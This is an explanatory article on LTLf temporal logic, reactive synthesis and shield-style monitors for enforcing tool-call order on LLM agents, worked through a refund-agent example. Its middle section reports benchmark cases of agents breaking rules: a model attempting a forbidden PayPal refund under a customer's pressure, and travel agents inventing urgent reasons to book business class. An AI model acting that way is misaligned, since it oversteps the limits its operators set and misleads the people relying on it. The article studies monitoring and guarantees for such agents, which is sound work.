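# Finite-horizon temporal specifications for AI agents: what LTLf synthesis can guarantee about a learned agent's episodes

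## What is to be guaranteed, and about which agents

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for stating what must happen, and in what order, during a process that ends. Its formulas add operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Reactive synthesis takes such a formula and computes a rule for acting that makes the formula true however the environment behaves. Both were developed in program verification and AI planning. They have lately become relevant to agents built on large language models, which book travel, issue refunds or edit databases through a series of tool calls (requests to outside software). The people who run these agents often care about the order of those calls. A synthesis result does not automatically apply to such an agent, because the agent acts on its trained weights rather than on the rule that the algorithm computed.

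### Episodes, propositions and traces

An *episode* is one bounded run of an agent, from start to end. To describe episodes in logic, a designer first chooses a list of *propositions*, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent issues a refund". The *trace* of an episode is the sequence recording which propositions hold at each step. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013), which set out LTLf, defines a trace as a finite word over the alphabet 2^P, where P is the set of propositions and 2^P is the set of all its subsets. Each letter of the word is the set of propositions true at that step. The trace omits anything the designer left out of P, so two episodes with very different conversations can have the same trace.

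The meaning of an LTLf rule also depends on what counts as a step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies LTLf rules to language-model agents and gives each of the agent's actions one position in the trace. A tool's result is added to the record of the call that produced it, and incoming messages take up no position. "Next" therefore means the agent's next action, even if several messages arrive in between.

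The running example follows the same convention. At each step, a customer-service agent makes one tool call, which checks the customer's identity, makes a refund, confirms a refund, or does something else, such as looking up an order or sending a reply. The agent may not make a refund until an identity check has succeeded. It must later confirm every refund it makes, and it must make at least one refund before the episode ends. The designer's only assumption about the outside world is that the identity check fails at most twice in an episode.

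Four propositions are enough for this. *Check*, *refund* and *confirm* are each true at a step where the agent makes that call, and *success* is true at a step where an identity check goes through. The agent controls the first three. The fourth belongs to the *environment*, a term that covers everything that settles the propositions outside the agent's control, including users, tool results and other agents. An episode with one failed check looks like this:

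| Step | Agent's call | Result | Propositions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check identity | fails | {check} |
| 2 | check identity | succeeds | {check, success} |
| 3 | refund | | {refund} |
| 4 | confirm | | {confirm} |

The rules in the running example are a simplified version of ones already used to test agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a retail scenario from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In that scenario, the agent must confirm who the user is before it does anything else, and may send a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The running example keeps the ordering but cannot express whose identity the agent checked, for which order, or where the money went. The duty to confirm and the limit on failed checks were added to make the example more instructive.

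### What synthesis guarantees

X denotes the environment's propositions and Y the agent's. A *strategy* is a function f : (2^X)* → 2^Y, which takes the finite sequence of environment moves so far and returns the agent's next move. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026), the agent moves first, so its move at step i is Yᵢ = f(X₀ … Xᵢ₋₁), with an empty history at the start. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015), which introduced LTLf synthesis, f also receives the current Xᵢ. The agent-first version is right for tool calls, because an agent that saw Xᵢ before choosing would know whether an identity check was going to succeed before making it.

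A strategy is *winning* for a formula φ if, for every infinite sequence X₀, X₁, X₂, … of environment moves, there is some step n at which the trace so far, (X₀ ∪ Y₀) … (Xₙ ∪ Yₙ), satisfies φ. If the designer assumes something about the environment, this has to hold only for the sequences that the assumption permits. A specification is *realizable* if it has a winning strategy. The computed strategy is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the formula against every permitted behaviour of the environment, however unlikely that behaviour is.

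One winning strategy for the refund agent, easy to find by hand, is to check identity until a check succeeds, then refund, then confirm, then stop. In the permitted environment, the first successful check can only be the first, second or third. The resulting episodes have three, four and five calls, and all of them obey the rules, which proves that the strategy wins.

Without the assumption about failed checks, the environment may fail every check. The agent can then only refund without a successful check or never refund, and both break the specification. The formula is still satisfiable, because any trace in which the first check succeeds satisfies it, but it is no longer realizable, because the agent cannot bring about such a trace on its own. Standard synthesis then returns no strategy. Cao and colleagues consider this all-or-nothing answer too restrictive for much practical work, since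 real environments are rarely adversarial, and they compute strategies that secure as many of several objectives as possible.

### The agent that runs is a different object

A deployed agent chooses its actions by a *policy*. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) represents a language-model agent's policy as a function π : H → Δ(A), from the history of the interaction (the task, the calls so far and the responses to them) to a probability distribution over tool calls. The agent draws its next call from that distribution. A strategy needs only the environment's half of the history, because its own past moves follow from f. A policy that samples also needs a record of the agent's past calls, because the agent could have drawn different ones at each step.

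The policy is also learned. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*). That objective doesn't include the formula unless someone adds it. Because the expected sum is an average, a rare forbidden refund may barely lower it.

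Finally, the policy is *opaque*, meaning that nobody can tell from its weights what it will do on a new history. An observer can feed it histories and record its calls, but only for as many histories as the budget allows. Checking three cases was enough for the strategy, but it is not enough for the policy. The case "one check has failed", which is a single history for the strategy, covers an unlimited number of conversations for the policy, and each of them may yield a different distribution over the next call.

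The theorem behind synthesis is about a fixed strategy acting in any environment, so it no longer applies when a learned policy replaces that strategy. The designer still knows that the task is possible, but not what the policy will do. Checking whether the task is possible is still useful, because a designer who learns that the rules are unrealizable can stop blaming the model.

Kamath and colleagues ran frontier models of late 2025 on the τ-bench retail and airline tasks without any guard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the tool-use rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. In one test script, a customer asks for a credit-card purchase to be refunded to a PayPal account instead, and threatens to complain if the agent declines. Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although the system prompt contained the rule against it. An average error rate understates the problem because the customer helps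 determine the history, and a hostile customer will look for histories on which the policy errs. Anand and colleagues found similar lapses in newer travel-booking experiments, where agents often tried to book business class after inventing an urgent reason for it, or never booked anything. The second lapse is easy to miss if one looks only for forbidden actions. It corresponds to a refund agent that checks identity, chats politely and ends the episode without a refund.

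Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on the specification, verification and enforcement of rules for language-model agents and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. (Their search closed in May 2026, so it missed the systems of that autumn.) Under their formal definition, a plan, meaning a finite sequence of the agent's actions, satisfies a formula if its trace does under LTLf semantics. A short program can check this for one episode once the trace exists, but a designer wants a guarantee, before any episode takes place, that every episode the policy could produce against every permitted environment satisfies the formula.

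There are four ways to carry all or part of the guarantee over to the running agent. The first is to run the strategy instead of the policy, which keeps the theorem intact but gives up everything the learned model was good at. The second is to filter the policy's actions, with a separate component that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed call before it takes effect. The third is to train the policy towards the formula, for instance by rewarding episodes that satisfy it. The fourth is to leave the policy as it is and verify or test it, proving what its size and form allow and sampling episodes to test the rest.

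### From circuits to agents that call tools

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in 1957. The problem is to decide whether some circuit can maintain a given logical relation between its input and output streams, whatever the inputs are, and to construct one if so. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* sorts the work that followed into three waves, the first of which ended with two solutions. In 1969, Büchi and Landweber treated the problem as a game between the system and its environment, in which a winning strategy for the system is a correct implementation. Michael Rabin solved it with automata on infinite trees. Both solutions started from a logic so expressive that no fixed-height tower of exponentials bounds the complexity of translating its formulas into automata.

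The second wave used temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had introduced to computer science in 1977 as a language for specifying programs. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) recalls that around 1981 Wolper and Emerson, working in different temporal logics, both treated any satisfiable specification as realizable. By that standard the refund agent passes even with no limit on failed checks. Such solutions work only if the environment cooperates fully, and in 1988 Roni Rosner argued that a realizable specification should hold against all environments, including hostile ones. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) adopts this requirement, and the guarantee described above is the same one. In the worst case, the computation takes time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, a result that by Pnueli's account discouraged research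 on the subject for a long time. A third wave, aimed at practical algorithms, began in the 2000s and led to a first competition between synthesis tools in 2014, on roughly 500 benchmark problems.

All of this work concerned systems that run forever. Meanwhile, planners and designers of business processes had been writing temporal formulas about runs that end, with little discussion of whether the difference mattered. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi showed that some familiar formulas change their meaning on finite traces, and two years later they solved synthesis for the finite case. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but synthesis becomes much easier in practice. It needs a deterministic automaton, and good algorithms for determinizing automata on infinite words have proved very hard to find, whereas the standard textbook construction works for finite words. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof,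 De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) credits the shift to finite traces with producing tools that scale better than any earlier ones for reactive synthesis.

Action filters originated separately, in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues set out to protect designs too complex to verify. Their *shield* is a small synthesized component that monitors the finished design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when necessary. Because the shield deals with only a few critical properties, synthesizing it can be feasible even when verifying or synthesizing the whole design is not. Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) applied shields to learned policies, which are also too complex to verify. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each decision or corrects the learner's choice afterwards, and its guarantee depends very little on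 the learner's internal workings. The guarantee covers only safety properties, which are those that a trace can only violate at a definite step, after which nothing can repair the violation. In the refund example, the ban on refunding before a successful check is a safety property, but the duties to refund and to confirm are not, because the agent might still perform them at any point before the episode ends.

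Research on logic and research on filters came together in work on agents that call tools. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues compiled LTLf rules into automata that block any call that would make a violation permanent. A month later, Anand and colleagues published a filter that also steers the agent towards duties it has yet to perform. They compute the filter from a two-player game between the agent and its environment, citing Pnueli and Rosner for the construction.

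## Writing an episode constraint as a formula and an automaton

To compute a strategy or check an episode, we first write the refund rules as a formula and then translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time. LTLf has the same syntax as linear temporal logic over infinite traces, and its formulas differ in meaning only because a finite trace has a last step.

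### The operators

A designer builds an LTLf formula from propositions, the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and a handful of temporal operators. A formula is true or false at each step, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at step 1. On a trace of n steps, the temporal operators work as follows:

| Formula | Name | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | i < n, and φ is true at step i + 1 |
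| Xʷ φ | weak next | i = n, or φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some step from i to n |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every step from i to n |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |

Only next and until are basic. F φ is short for true U φ, G φ for ¬F¬φ, and Xʷ φ for ¬X¬φ. The current step counts as part of the future, so F confirm is already true at a step where the agent confirms. All but the last row follow the 2015 synthesis paper by De Giacomo and Vardi. (In their 2013 paper, De Giacomo and Vardi paraphrase "until" with its two operands exchanged, but the formal clause there agrees with the table.)

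The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires ψ to happen at some point. "Weak until" also allows φ to hold to the end of the trace without ψ ever happening. Patrizi's *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* uses it for a robot that must have permission before entering a restricted area, written as (¬inArea U getPermission) ∨ G ¬inArea. A robot that never gets permission satisfies this rule if it never enters the area.

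### What the last step changes

At the last step, X φ is false and Xʷ φ is true, whatever φ is. On an infinite trace the two operators coincide, because there is always a next step. The difference matters to a designer who wants a confirmation immediately after each refund, because an episode that stops right after a refund violates G(refund → X confirm) but satisfies G(refund → Xʷ confirm). Notation also varies between papers. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain X for weak next and X[!] for strong next, so formulas borrowed from it have to be translated.

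Some formulas also reduce to simpler conditions because a finite trace has a last step. On an infinite trace, G F p ("always eventually p") means that p holds infinitely often, but on a finite trace it requires only that p hold at the last step, n. F p must be true at step n, and no step follows n, so p must hold there. Conversely, if p holds at step n, F p is true at every step. F G p ("from some point on, always p") reduces to the same condition. De Giacomo and Vardi concluded in 2013 that directly nesting these two operators is never meaningful in LTLf. A designer who writes G F confirm, hoping for regular confirmations, constrains only the final call.

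An implication between the two operators restores a useful meaning. G(refund → F confirm) requires a confirmation after every refund. Pairs of such rules can still be too restrictive on a finite trace. Patrizi considers G(A → F B) ∧ G(B → F A), which on an infinite trace lets A and B alternate forever. Let A be a refund and B a confirmation, with one call per step. In a finite episode, the last refund would require a later confirmation, which would require a still later refund, so the agent can obey both rules only by never refunding or confirming.

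### The refund rules as a formula

From here on, *verified* is the name for the proposition that appeared earlier as *success*. The rules for the refund agent are then

(¬refund W verified) ∧ G(refund → F confirm) ∧ F refund

Each conjunct follows a standard pattern in Declare, a language for business processes with a fixed set of LTLf formulas. In Patrizi's list, ¬refund W verified is a *precedence* constraint, G(refund → F confirm) is a *response* constraint, and F refund is an *existence* constraint.

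Replacing W with U in the precedence constraint would make no difference here, because F refund requires a refund and a successful check must come before it. But if the designer later dropped F refund, the version with U would require a successful check in every episode, including one in which the customer only asks for opening hours.

The formula omits the limit of two failed checks because that limit restricts the environment, not the agent. A single confirmation satisfies the formula for any number of earlier refunds, which the designer may not have intended.

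### Building the automaton

The general construction translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and then makes it deterministic. For a formula this small, *progression* gets to the same result with less work. After each step, progression rewrites the formula into the one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. When φ and ψ contain no temporal operators, the rules are short:

- F φ disappears once φ has held, and otherwise stays.
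- G φ stays as long as φ holds, and becomes false when φ fails.
- φ W ψ disappears once ψ has held, stays if only φ held, and becomes false if neither did.

If φ itself contains a temporal operator, G φ stays and adds whatever φ still requires.

A failed check leaves the refund formula unchanged. A successful check removes the precedence conjunct. A refund after that removes F refund but adds F confirm, and a confirmation removes F confirm again. A refund before any successful check makes the precedence conjunct false, and the whole formula with it. After merging equivalent formulas, only five remain, and each becomes a state of the automaton:

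| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Successful check | Refund | Confirm | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Not verified (start) | the whole formula | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Verified | G(refund → F confirm) ∧ F refund | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Refund awaiting confirmation | G(refund → F confirm) ∧ F confirm | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Refund confirmed (accepting) | G(refund → F confirm) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
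| 4. Violated | false | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last four columns give the next state. The formula has three propositions, which make eight possible letters, but only four can occur because each step has one call. "Anything else" covers failed checks, order lookups and replies to the customer.

A trace satisfies the formula if it ends in an accepting state. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a trace may end at a given step by progressing the formula twice, once as if the trace continued and once as if it stopped. When the trace stops, any "eventually" still outstanding becomes false, while an "always" that has held so far becomes true. State 3 is the only accepting state here because it is the only one with nothing outstanding.

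The episode in the earlier table, with its one failed check, goes through the states 0 → 0 → 1 → 2 → 3, so it satisfies the formula. Suppose another agent checks successfully, refunds, confirms, and then makes a second refund before it stops. Its states are 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 2. This trace violates the formula because it ends in state 2, but it would have satisfied the formula if it had ended one call earlier.

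Winkler and colleagues use four verdicts, which depend on whether the trace so far satisfies the formula and whether any continuation could change that. State 3 is "currently satisfied". States 0, 1 and 2 are "currently violated", so an episode in one of them can still succeed. State 4 is "permanently violated". "Permanently satisfied" never occurs in this example, because another refund can always make confirmation necessary again. The table doesn't show whether the agent can guarantee reaching state 3 when the environment is unhelpful, or who decides that the episode ends there.

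### What LTLf cannot count

LTLf can express exactly what first-order logic can express about finite sequences of steps. In first-order logic, the response rule is "for every step x with a refund, there is a step y ≥ x with a confirmation". *Star-free* regular expressions have the same power. They combine sets of traces by union, concatenation and complement, but have no operator for unrestricted repetition. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, but finite automata can also express properties that LTLf cannot.

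No LTLf formula expresses the rule "the episode has an even number of steps", although an automaton with two states can recognize it. To express such rules, De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf), which allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators. LDLf can express everything that a finite automaton can recognize, and reasoning in it has the same worst-case complexity as in LTLf.

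Even LDLf cannot express unbounded counting, such as a requirement that the agent send exactly as many confirmations as it makes refunds. If an automaton with k states reads the k + 1 traces that contain 0, 1, …, k refunds after a successful check, two of these traces must end in the same state. The automaton then accepts the same continuations of both, although they need different numbers of confirmations. A fixed limit can be expressed. For example, "at most two refunds" is ¬F(refund ∧ X F(refund ∧ X F refund)), and the automaton just needs extra states for the count.

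Amounts of money are even harder to express, because a proposition is only true or false and can't hold a number. Xiao and colleagues keep the numbers outside the automaton. Their monitor maintains counters, such as the number of calls to a tool, and at each step evaluates comparisons on the proposed call and the counters. The automaton receives only the resulting truth values, so it stays finite. In their example, approval has occurred, the limit is $42, and the agent proposes a refund of $50. The test "amount ≤ 42" is false, so the monitor blocks the call.

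The drawback is that the automaton treats each comparison as an independent proposition, so its transitions don't reflect the fact that a count cannot be both at most five and above seven. Xiao and colleagues add such facts separately when they check a library of rules for conflicts, but this does not help determine what can still happen later in an episode. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a number x that must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some step. After the values 0 and 3, no continuation can satisfy the rule, yet the automaton's state is only "currently violated". Similarly, if an agent's refunds must at some point total exactly $100, such a monitor would allow the total to jump from $90 to $130 and still treat the rule as satisfiable, even though the total can no longer equal $100.

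No monitor can fully account for the arithmetic in every formula. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) restates an earlier result that the problem is unsolvable for linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Some special cases are solvable. For example, Winkler and colleagues prove that their method always terminates if every test compares rational variables only with each other or with constants. A running total falls outside this class because it adds an amount at each refund.

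When the limit is small, the designer can put the total back into the automaton's states. A whole-dollar total from $0 to $42 has 43 possible values, so the refund automaton would grow to at most 4 × 43 + 1 = 173 states. The propositions would also have to record the amount of each refund. Any later reasoning about what the agent can still achieve would then include the total.

### The cost of the construction

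Five states is far below the worst case. In the construction by De Giacomo and Vardi, a state of the nondeterministic automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, so m subformulas can give 2^m states. Each state of the deterministic automaton is a set of states that the nondeterministic one could be in, so there can be 2^(2^m) of them. For ten subformulas, roughly the size of the refund formula, this bound is 2^1024, a number with 309 digits.

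This kind of growth arises, for example, with rules that refer to a distance from the end. "The eleventh call from the end is an identity check" can be written as a short formula with one F, ten Xs and a marker for the last step. While the episode is running, any of the latest eleven calls may turn out to be the eleventh from the end. The automaton therefore needs a separate state for every pattern of checks among those calls, or 2^11 = 2,048 states.

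In practice, most difficulties come from large conjunctions. Winkler and colleagues mined rules from real business-process logs, joined the rules for each log into one formula, and monitored it on traces from that log with a limit of three minutes per run. Monitors that built the automaton first finished 2,621 of 3,637 runs, and almost all their time-outs occurred during construction. Progression, which builds nothing in advance, finished 3,535. Where both methods succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast, so it is still worth building for a modest set of rules that will apply to many episodes.

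Xiao and colleagues also use progression, and they keep each rule as a separate formula. Their monitor reports a permanent violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to false, which can happen later than necessary. For example, F refund ∧ G ¬refund can never be satisfied, but simplifying it after each step may not reveal this. Winkler and colleagues catch such cases immediately by testing after every step whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. These tests took 62% of the running time on average. Progression follows one trace at a time, but synthesis must handle every trace the environment could produce, so the size of the automaton remains a concern for synthesis.

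### Rules about the past

A designer can avoid one of the two exponentials by writing the rule about the past. *Pure-past LTL* evaluates a formula at the last step of the trace and looks backwards. Y φ ("yesterday") is true if there is a previous step and φ held there. O φ ("once") is true if φ has held at some step so far, and H φ ("historically") if it has held at every step so far. φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ held at some step k, possibly the current one, and φ has held at every step after k. The refund rules become

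H(refund → O verified) ∧ (¬refund S confirm) ∧ O refund

At the end of the episode, every refund must have followed a successful check, no refund may have occurred since the latest confirmation, and there must have been at least one refund.

Pure-past formulas require less computation because their truth at any step depends only on what has already happened. O verified is true now if the current check succeeds or if O verified was true one step ago. Every other past operator has a similar rule, so one bit of memory per temporal subformula is enough. The refund rules need four bits, which give at most sixteen states, and standard minimization reduces these to the same five as before. In general, m bits give at most 2^m states. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, derive this single-exponential bound from an older theorem about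 automata that read words in reverse. Aminof and colleagues add that an algorithm can produce a compact, symbolic description of the automaton in time linear in the formula's length. The worst-case time for synthesis drops from doubly to singly exponential.

Pure-past LTL can express the same rules as LTLf, but translating between the two can add more work than it saves. The best translation De Giacomo and colleagues could give may make a formula triply exponentially longer, and the growth is at least exponential in the worst case. A designer therefore benefits from pure-past LTL only by writing the rule in that form from the start.

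Permission rules often suit this form. For example, a stricter refund policy might require a new successful check before each refund. In pure-past LTL this is H(refund → Y(¬refund S verified)), which has the same shape as De Giacomo and colleagues' rule that a passenger must buy a new ticket before every bus ride. The LTLf version needs two conjuncts, (¬refund W verified) ∧ G(refund → Xʷ(¬refund W verified)). The next operator Xʷ must be weak because a strong next would prevent any episode from ending on a refund.

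## Computing a strategy that wins against every environment

Once the refund rules are expressed as an automaton, synthesis becomes a game that the agent and the environment play on its states. In each round, the agent chooses a call, the environment chooses the result, and the automaton moves to its next state. The agent wins if the play reaches an accepting state after finitely many rounds, and otherwise the environment wins. This is called a *reachability game*.

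The refund automaton first needs to count failed identity checks, because the designer assumes that at most two will fail. State 0 ("not verified") therefore splits into 0a, 0b and 0c, for zero, one and two failed checks. In 0c, the next check must succeed. The other states don't need a count, because once a check has succeeded, later results change nothing. The resulting game has seven states.

### Who moves first

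Suppose a rule requires the agent to check identity exactly when the identity service is up. If the environment moves first, the agent sees whether the service is up and can obey. If the agent moves first, the environment can take the service down whenever the agent checks and bring it up whenever the agent does something else, so the rule is unrealizable. An agent that can win when it moves first can also win when it moves second, since it can ignore the extra information, but the reverse does not hold.

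The controller is usually called a *Moore machine* if the agent moves first and a *Mealy machine* if the environment does (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*). The refund game's controller is a Moore machine. De Giacomo and Vardi let a strategy see the environment's current move, but their algorithm has the agent choose first. The account below follows *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026), which has the agent move first in both the definition of a strategy and the algorithm.

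### Working backwards from acceptance

The algorithm starts from the accepting states and repeatedly adds states from which the agent can force its way into the set it already has. Let F be the set of accepting states, and let δ(s, Y ∪ X) be the state that follows s when the agent plays Y and the environment replies X. Then

W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ {s : for some Y, every permitted X gives δ(s, Y ∪ X) ∈ Wᵢ}

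(The standard definition uses "every X". The word "permitted" is added here because the number of failed checks is limited.) There are finitely many states, so the sets stop growing after at most as many rounds as there are states. The final set W is the *winning region*. The *distance* of a state is the smallest i such that Wᵢ contains it, which is the number of further steps the agent needs in the worst case.

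In the refund game, each round adds exactly one state:

| Round | State added | Agent's call | Next state | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 3. Refund confirmed | none needed | | 0 |
| W₁ | 2. Refund awaiting confirmation | confirm | 3 | 1 |
| W₂ | 1. Verified | refund | 2 | 2 |
| W₃ | 0c. Not verified, two failed checks | check | 1 | 3 |
| W₄ | 0b. Not verified, one failed check | check | 1 or 0c | 4 |
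| W₅ | 0a. Not verified, no failed checks (start) | check | 1 or 0b | 5 |

State 4 ("violated") never joins the winning set, because every call from it leads back to it. The start state is in W₅, so the specification is realizable and the agent needs at most five calls. If the first check succeeds, the agent moves directly from distance 5 to distance 2.

Without the limit on failed checks, there would be a single "not verified" state, and a check there could leave the agent in that state. The computation would stop at W₂ without adding the start state, which is how the algorithm detects an unrealizable specification.

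### Why the strategy works

In every state at distance d > 0, the strategy makes a call that leads into W_{d−1} whatever the result. Such a call exists because the algorithm adds a state in round d only if it has one. Each call lowers the distance by at least one, so an agent that starts at distance d reaches distance 0 within d calls. The states at distance 0 are the accepting states, and the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, so the trace satisfies the formula at that point.

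The algorithm also finds every state from which the agent has a winning strategy. From a state outside W, every call has at least one permitted result that leads to a state outside W, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the first state to W. The environment can therefore keep the play outside W forever. W contains every accepting state, so no strategy wins from a state outside W.

The theorem applies to one particular machine, made up of the automaton and a chosen call for each winning state. For every permitted sequence of results, this machine produces a trace that satisfies the formula at some step, but the trace may stop satisfying it later. For example, a refund agent that continues from state 3 and makes another refund is back at distance 1. Weinhuber and colleagues therefore give the agent a separate "done" action to end the play when it reaches an accepting state.

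The proof depends on the distance falling, which staying in the winning region does not guarantee. An agent that only looks up orders in state 1 stays at distance 2 forever, so its trace never satisfies the formula. The unguarded agents that never booked a trip failed this way.

The distances depend only on the game, so they are the same for a learned policy as for the computed strategy. If a policy reaches state 2 by any route, one confirmation will complete the task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will send it. De Giacomo and Vardi's construction keeps *every* call that lowers the distance instead of picking one, which is useful for filtering a policy's actions. In the refund game, each state has only one such call.

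### The cost in the worst case

De Giacomo and Vardi show that the backward computation solves the game in time linear in the number of states, so the two exponentials come entirely from translating the formula into a deterministic automaton. They also prove a matching lower bound by encoding the computations of alternating Turing machines with exponential space as synthesis problems. LTLf synthesis is therefore *2EXPTIME-complete*, which means that doubly exponential time is enough for every formula and no algorithm can solve all of them in substantially less.

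Some problems are easier, such as conditional planning, where the designer lists the possible outcomes of each action and the agent must reach a goal whatever happens. These problems can be solved without making the automaton deterministic, which avoids one exponential blowup. For LTLf in general, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) remark in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* that doubly exponential growth is rare in practice. Better tools can't change the worst case, so their developers compete to handle the formulas that people actually write, or at least those in the benchmark sets.

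### How tools avoid the full automaton

One way to save memory is to stop listing states individually. *Symbolic* tools number the states in binary and describe a set of states by a Boolean formula over the bits. Seven states need three bits, and a hundred million need only 27. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) presented the tool Syft, which stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs in which common parts of a formula appear only once. Let Z be the bits of the current state, let η(X, Y, Z) be the bits of the next one, and let wᵢ(Z) be true exactly for the states in Wᵢ. One round of the backward computation is then

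tᵢ₊₁(Z, Y) = tᵢ(Z, Y) ∨ (¬wᵢ(Z) ∧ ∀X wᵢ(η(X, Y, Z)))

wᵢ₊₁(Z) = ∃Y tᵢ₊₁(Z, Y)

with both w₀ and t₀ true exactly at the accepting states. The formula t collects the winning moves. The condition ¬wᵢ(Z) admits a move only in the round in which its state first becomes winning, so t contains only moves that lower the distance.

Syft still had to start from a complete automaton, and building it remained the bottleneck. *Compositional* tools build automata for parts of the formula, shrink each one to its smallest equivalent, and combine them. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) uses this method to keep the final automaton small.

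*On-the-fly* tools work forwards from the initial formula, creating new states by progression, as a monitor does, and stop once they have determined which player wins from the start. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, explain that loops complicate this because the search may return to a state it hasn't settled yet, for example when a check fails and leaves the agent where it was. Their tool, Tople, finds groups of states that can all reach one another and settles each group with a small backward computation. It first tries moves that lead towards the nearest acceptance, and it reuses earlier results. If the remaining obligations in a new state follow logically from those in a state already known to be winning, the new state is winning too.

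Li and colleagues combine the last two ideas in a tool called Cosy. It treats each conjunct of the specification as a separate game, merges all the losing states into one, and shrinks the result before combining it with the others. If any conjunct is unrealizable by itself, so is the whole specification, and Cosy can stop at once. But conjuncts that are each realizable alone can be unrealizable together, as the three refund rules are without the limit on failed checks. The agent can obey the precedence rule alone by never refunding, the existence rule by refunding immediately, and the response rule by confirming whatever it refunds.

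Li and colleagues compared five tools, with 30 minutes and 10 GB of memory per problem:

| Tool | Method | Solved, all 3,380 problems | Solved, 1,689 conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosy | compositional and on-the-fly | 3,149 | 1,590 |
| Nike | on-the-fly | 3,000 | 1,462 |
| Tople | on-the-fly | 2,883 | 1,299 |
| LydiaSyft | full automaton, then backward | 2,835 | 1,395 |
| Lisa | full automaton, then backward | 2,169 | 1,340 |

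These totals are limited evidence about refund agents, because 3,200 of the 3,380 problems are randomly generated. Much of Cosy's lead also comes from recognizing impossible specifications. Of the 1,590 conjunctions it solved, 1,031 contained a conjunct that was unrealizable by itself. Nike solved slightly more of the realizable random and pattern-based conjunctions, 391 to Cosy's 388, but Cosy solved 57 of the hand-designed two-player games to Nike's 20. Cosy's early check would probably be most useful to a designer who is still drafting rules and getting some of them wrong.

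That comparison leaves out ltlfsynt, which Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*. It translates the formula directly into decision diagrams whose endpoints are successor states, and solves the game while it builds them. It outperformed the existing tools on its developers' benchmark suite. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the approach to games in which the agent cannot see everything the environment does. On three benchmark families, the new version was 27.65 to 126.6 times faster than the better of two earlier tools. Solving the game during construction rather than afterwards made it only 1.17 to 16.54 times faster, so much of the improvement must come from elsewhere in the design, most likely the new representation.

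### New goals and competing goals

So far the rules have stayed fixed for the whole episode, but an operator may add one partway through, such as "no more refunds from now on". The agent then needs a strategy that satisfies the new rule from the current step and the old rules from the beginning of the episode. If the instruction arrives in state 3, the agent can comply. If it arrives in state 1, the agent must still issue a refund under the old rules, so it can't satisfy both the old rules and the new one.

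De Giacomo and colleagues solve this problem by keeping the automaton for each goal in memory and updating its current state after every step. When a new goal arrives, their tool builds an automaton for that goal alone, combines it with the stored ones, and solves the resulting game from the current states. The worst-case running time is still doubly exponential in the goals, but only polynomial in the length of the history. They compared this method with one that rewrites the old formulas by progression and rebuilds their automata each time, allowing an hour per test. In a simple plant-watering problem with one plant, the method with stored automata added all 30 goals, averaging 9 seconds each, while rebuilding added 19, averaging 155 seconds each. In a problem where the agent controls a binary counter, both methods could add goals with eight bits, but neither could add any with nine.

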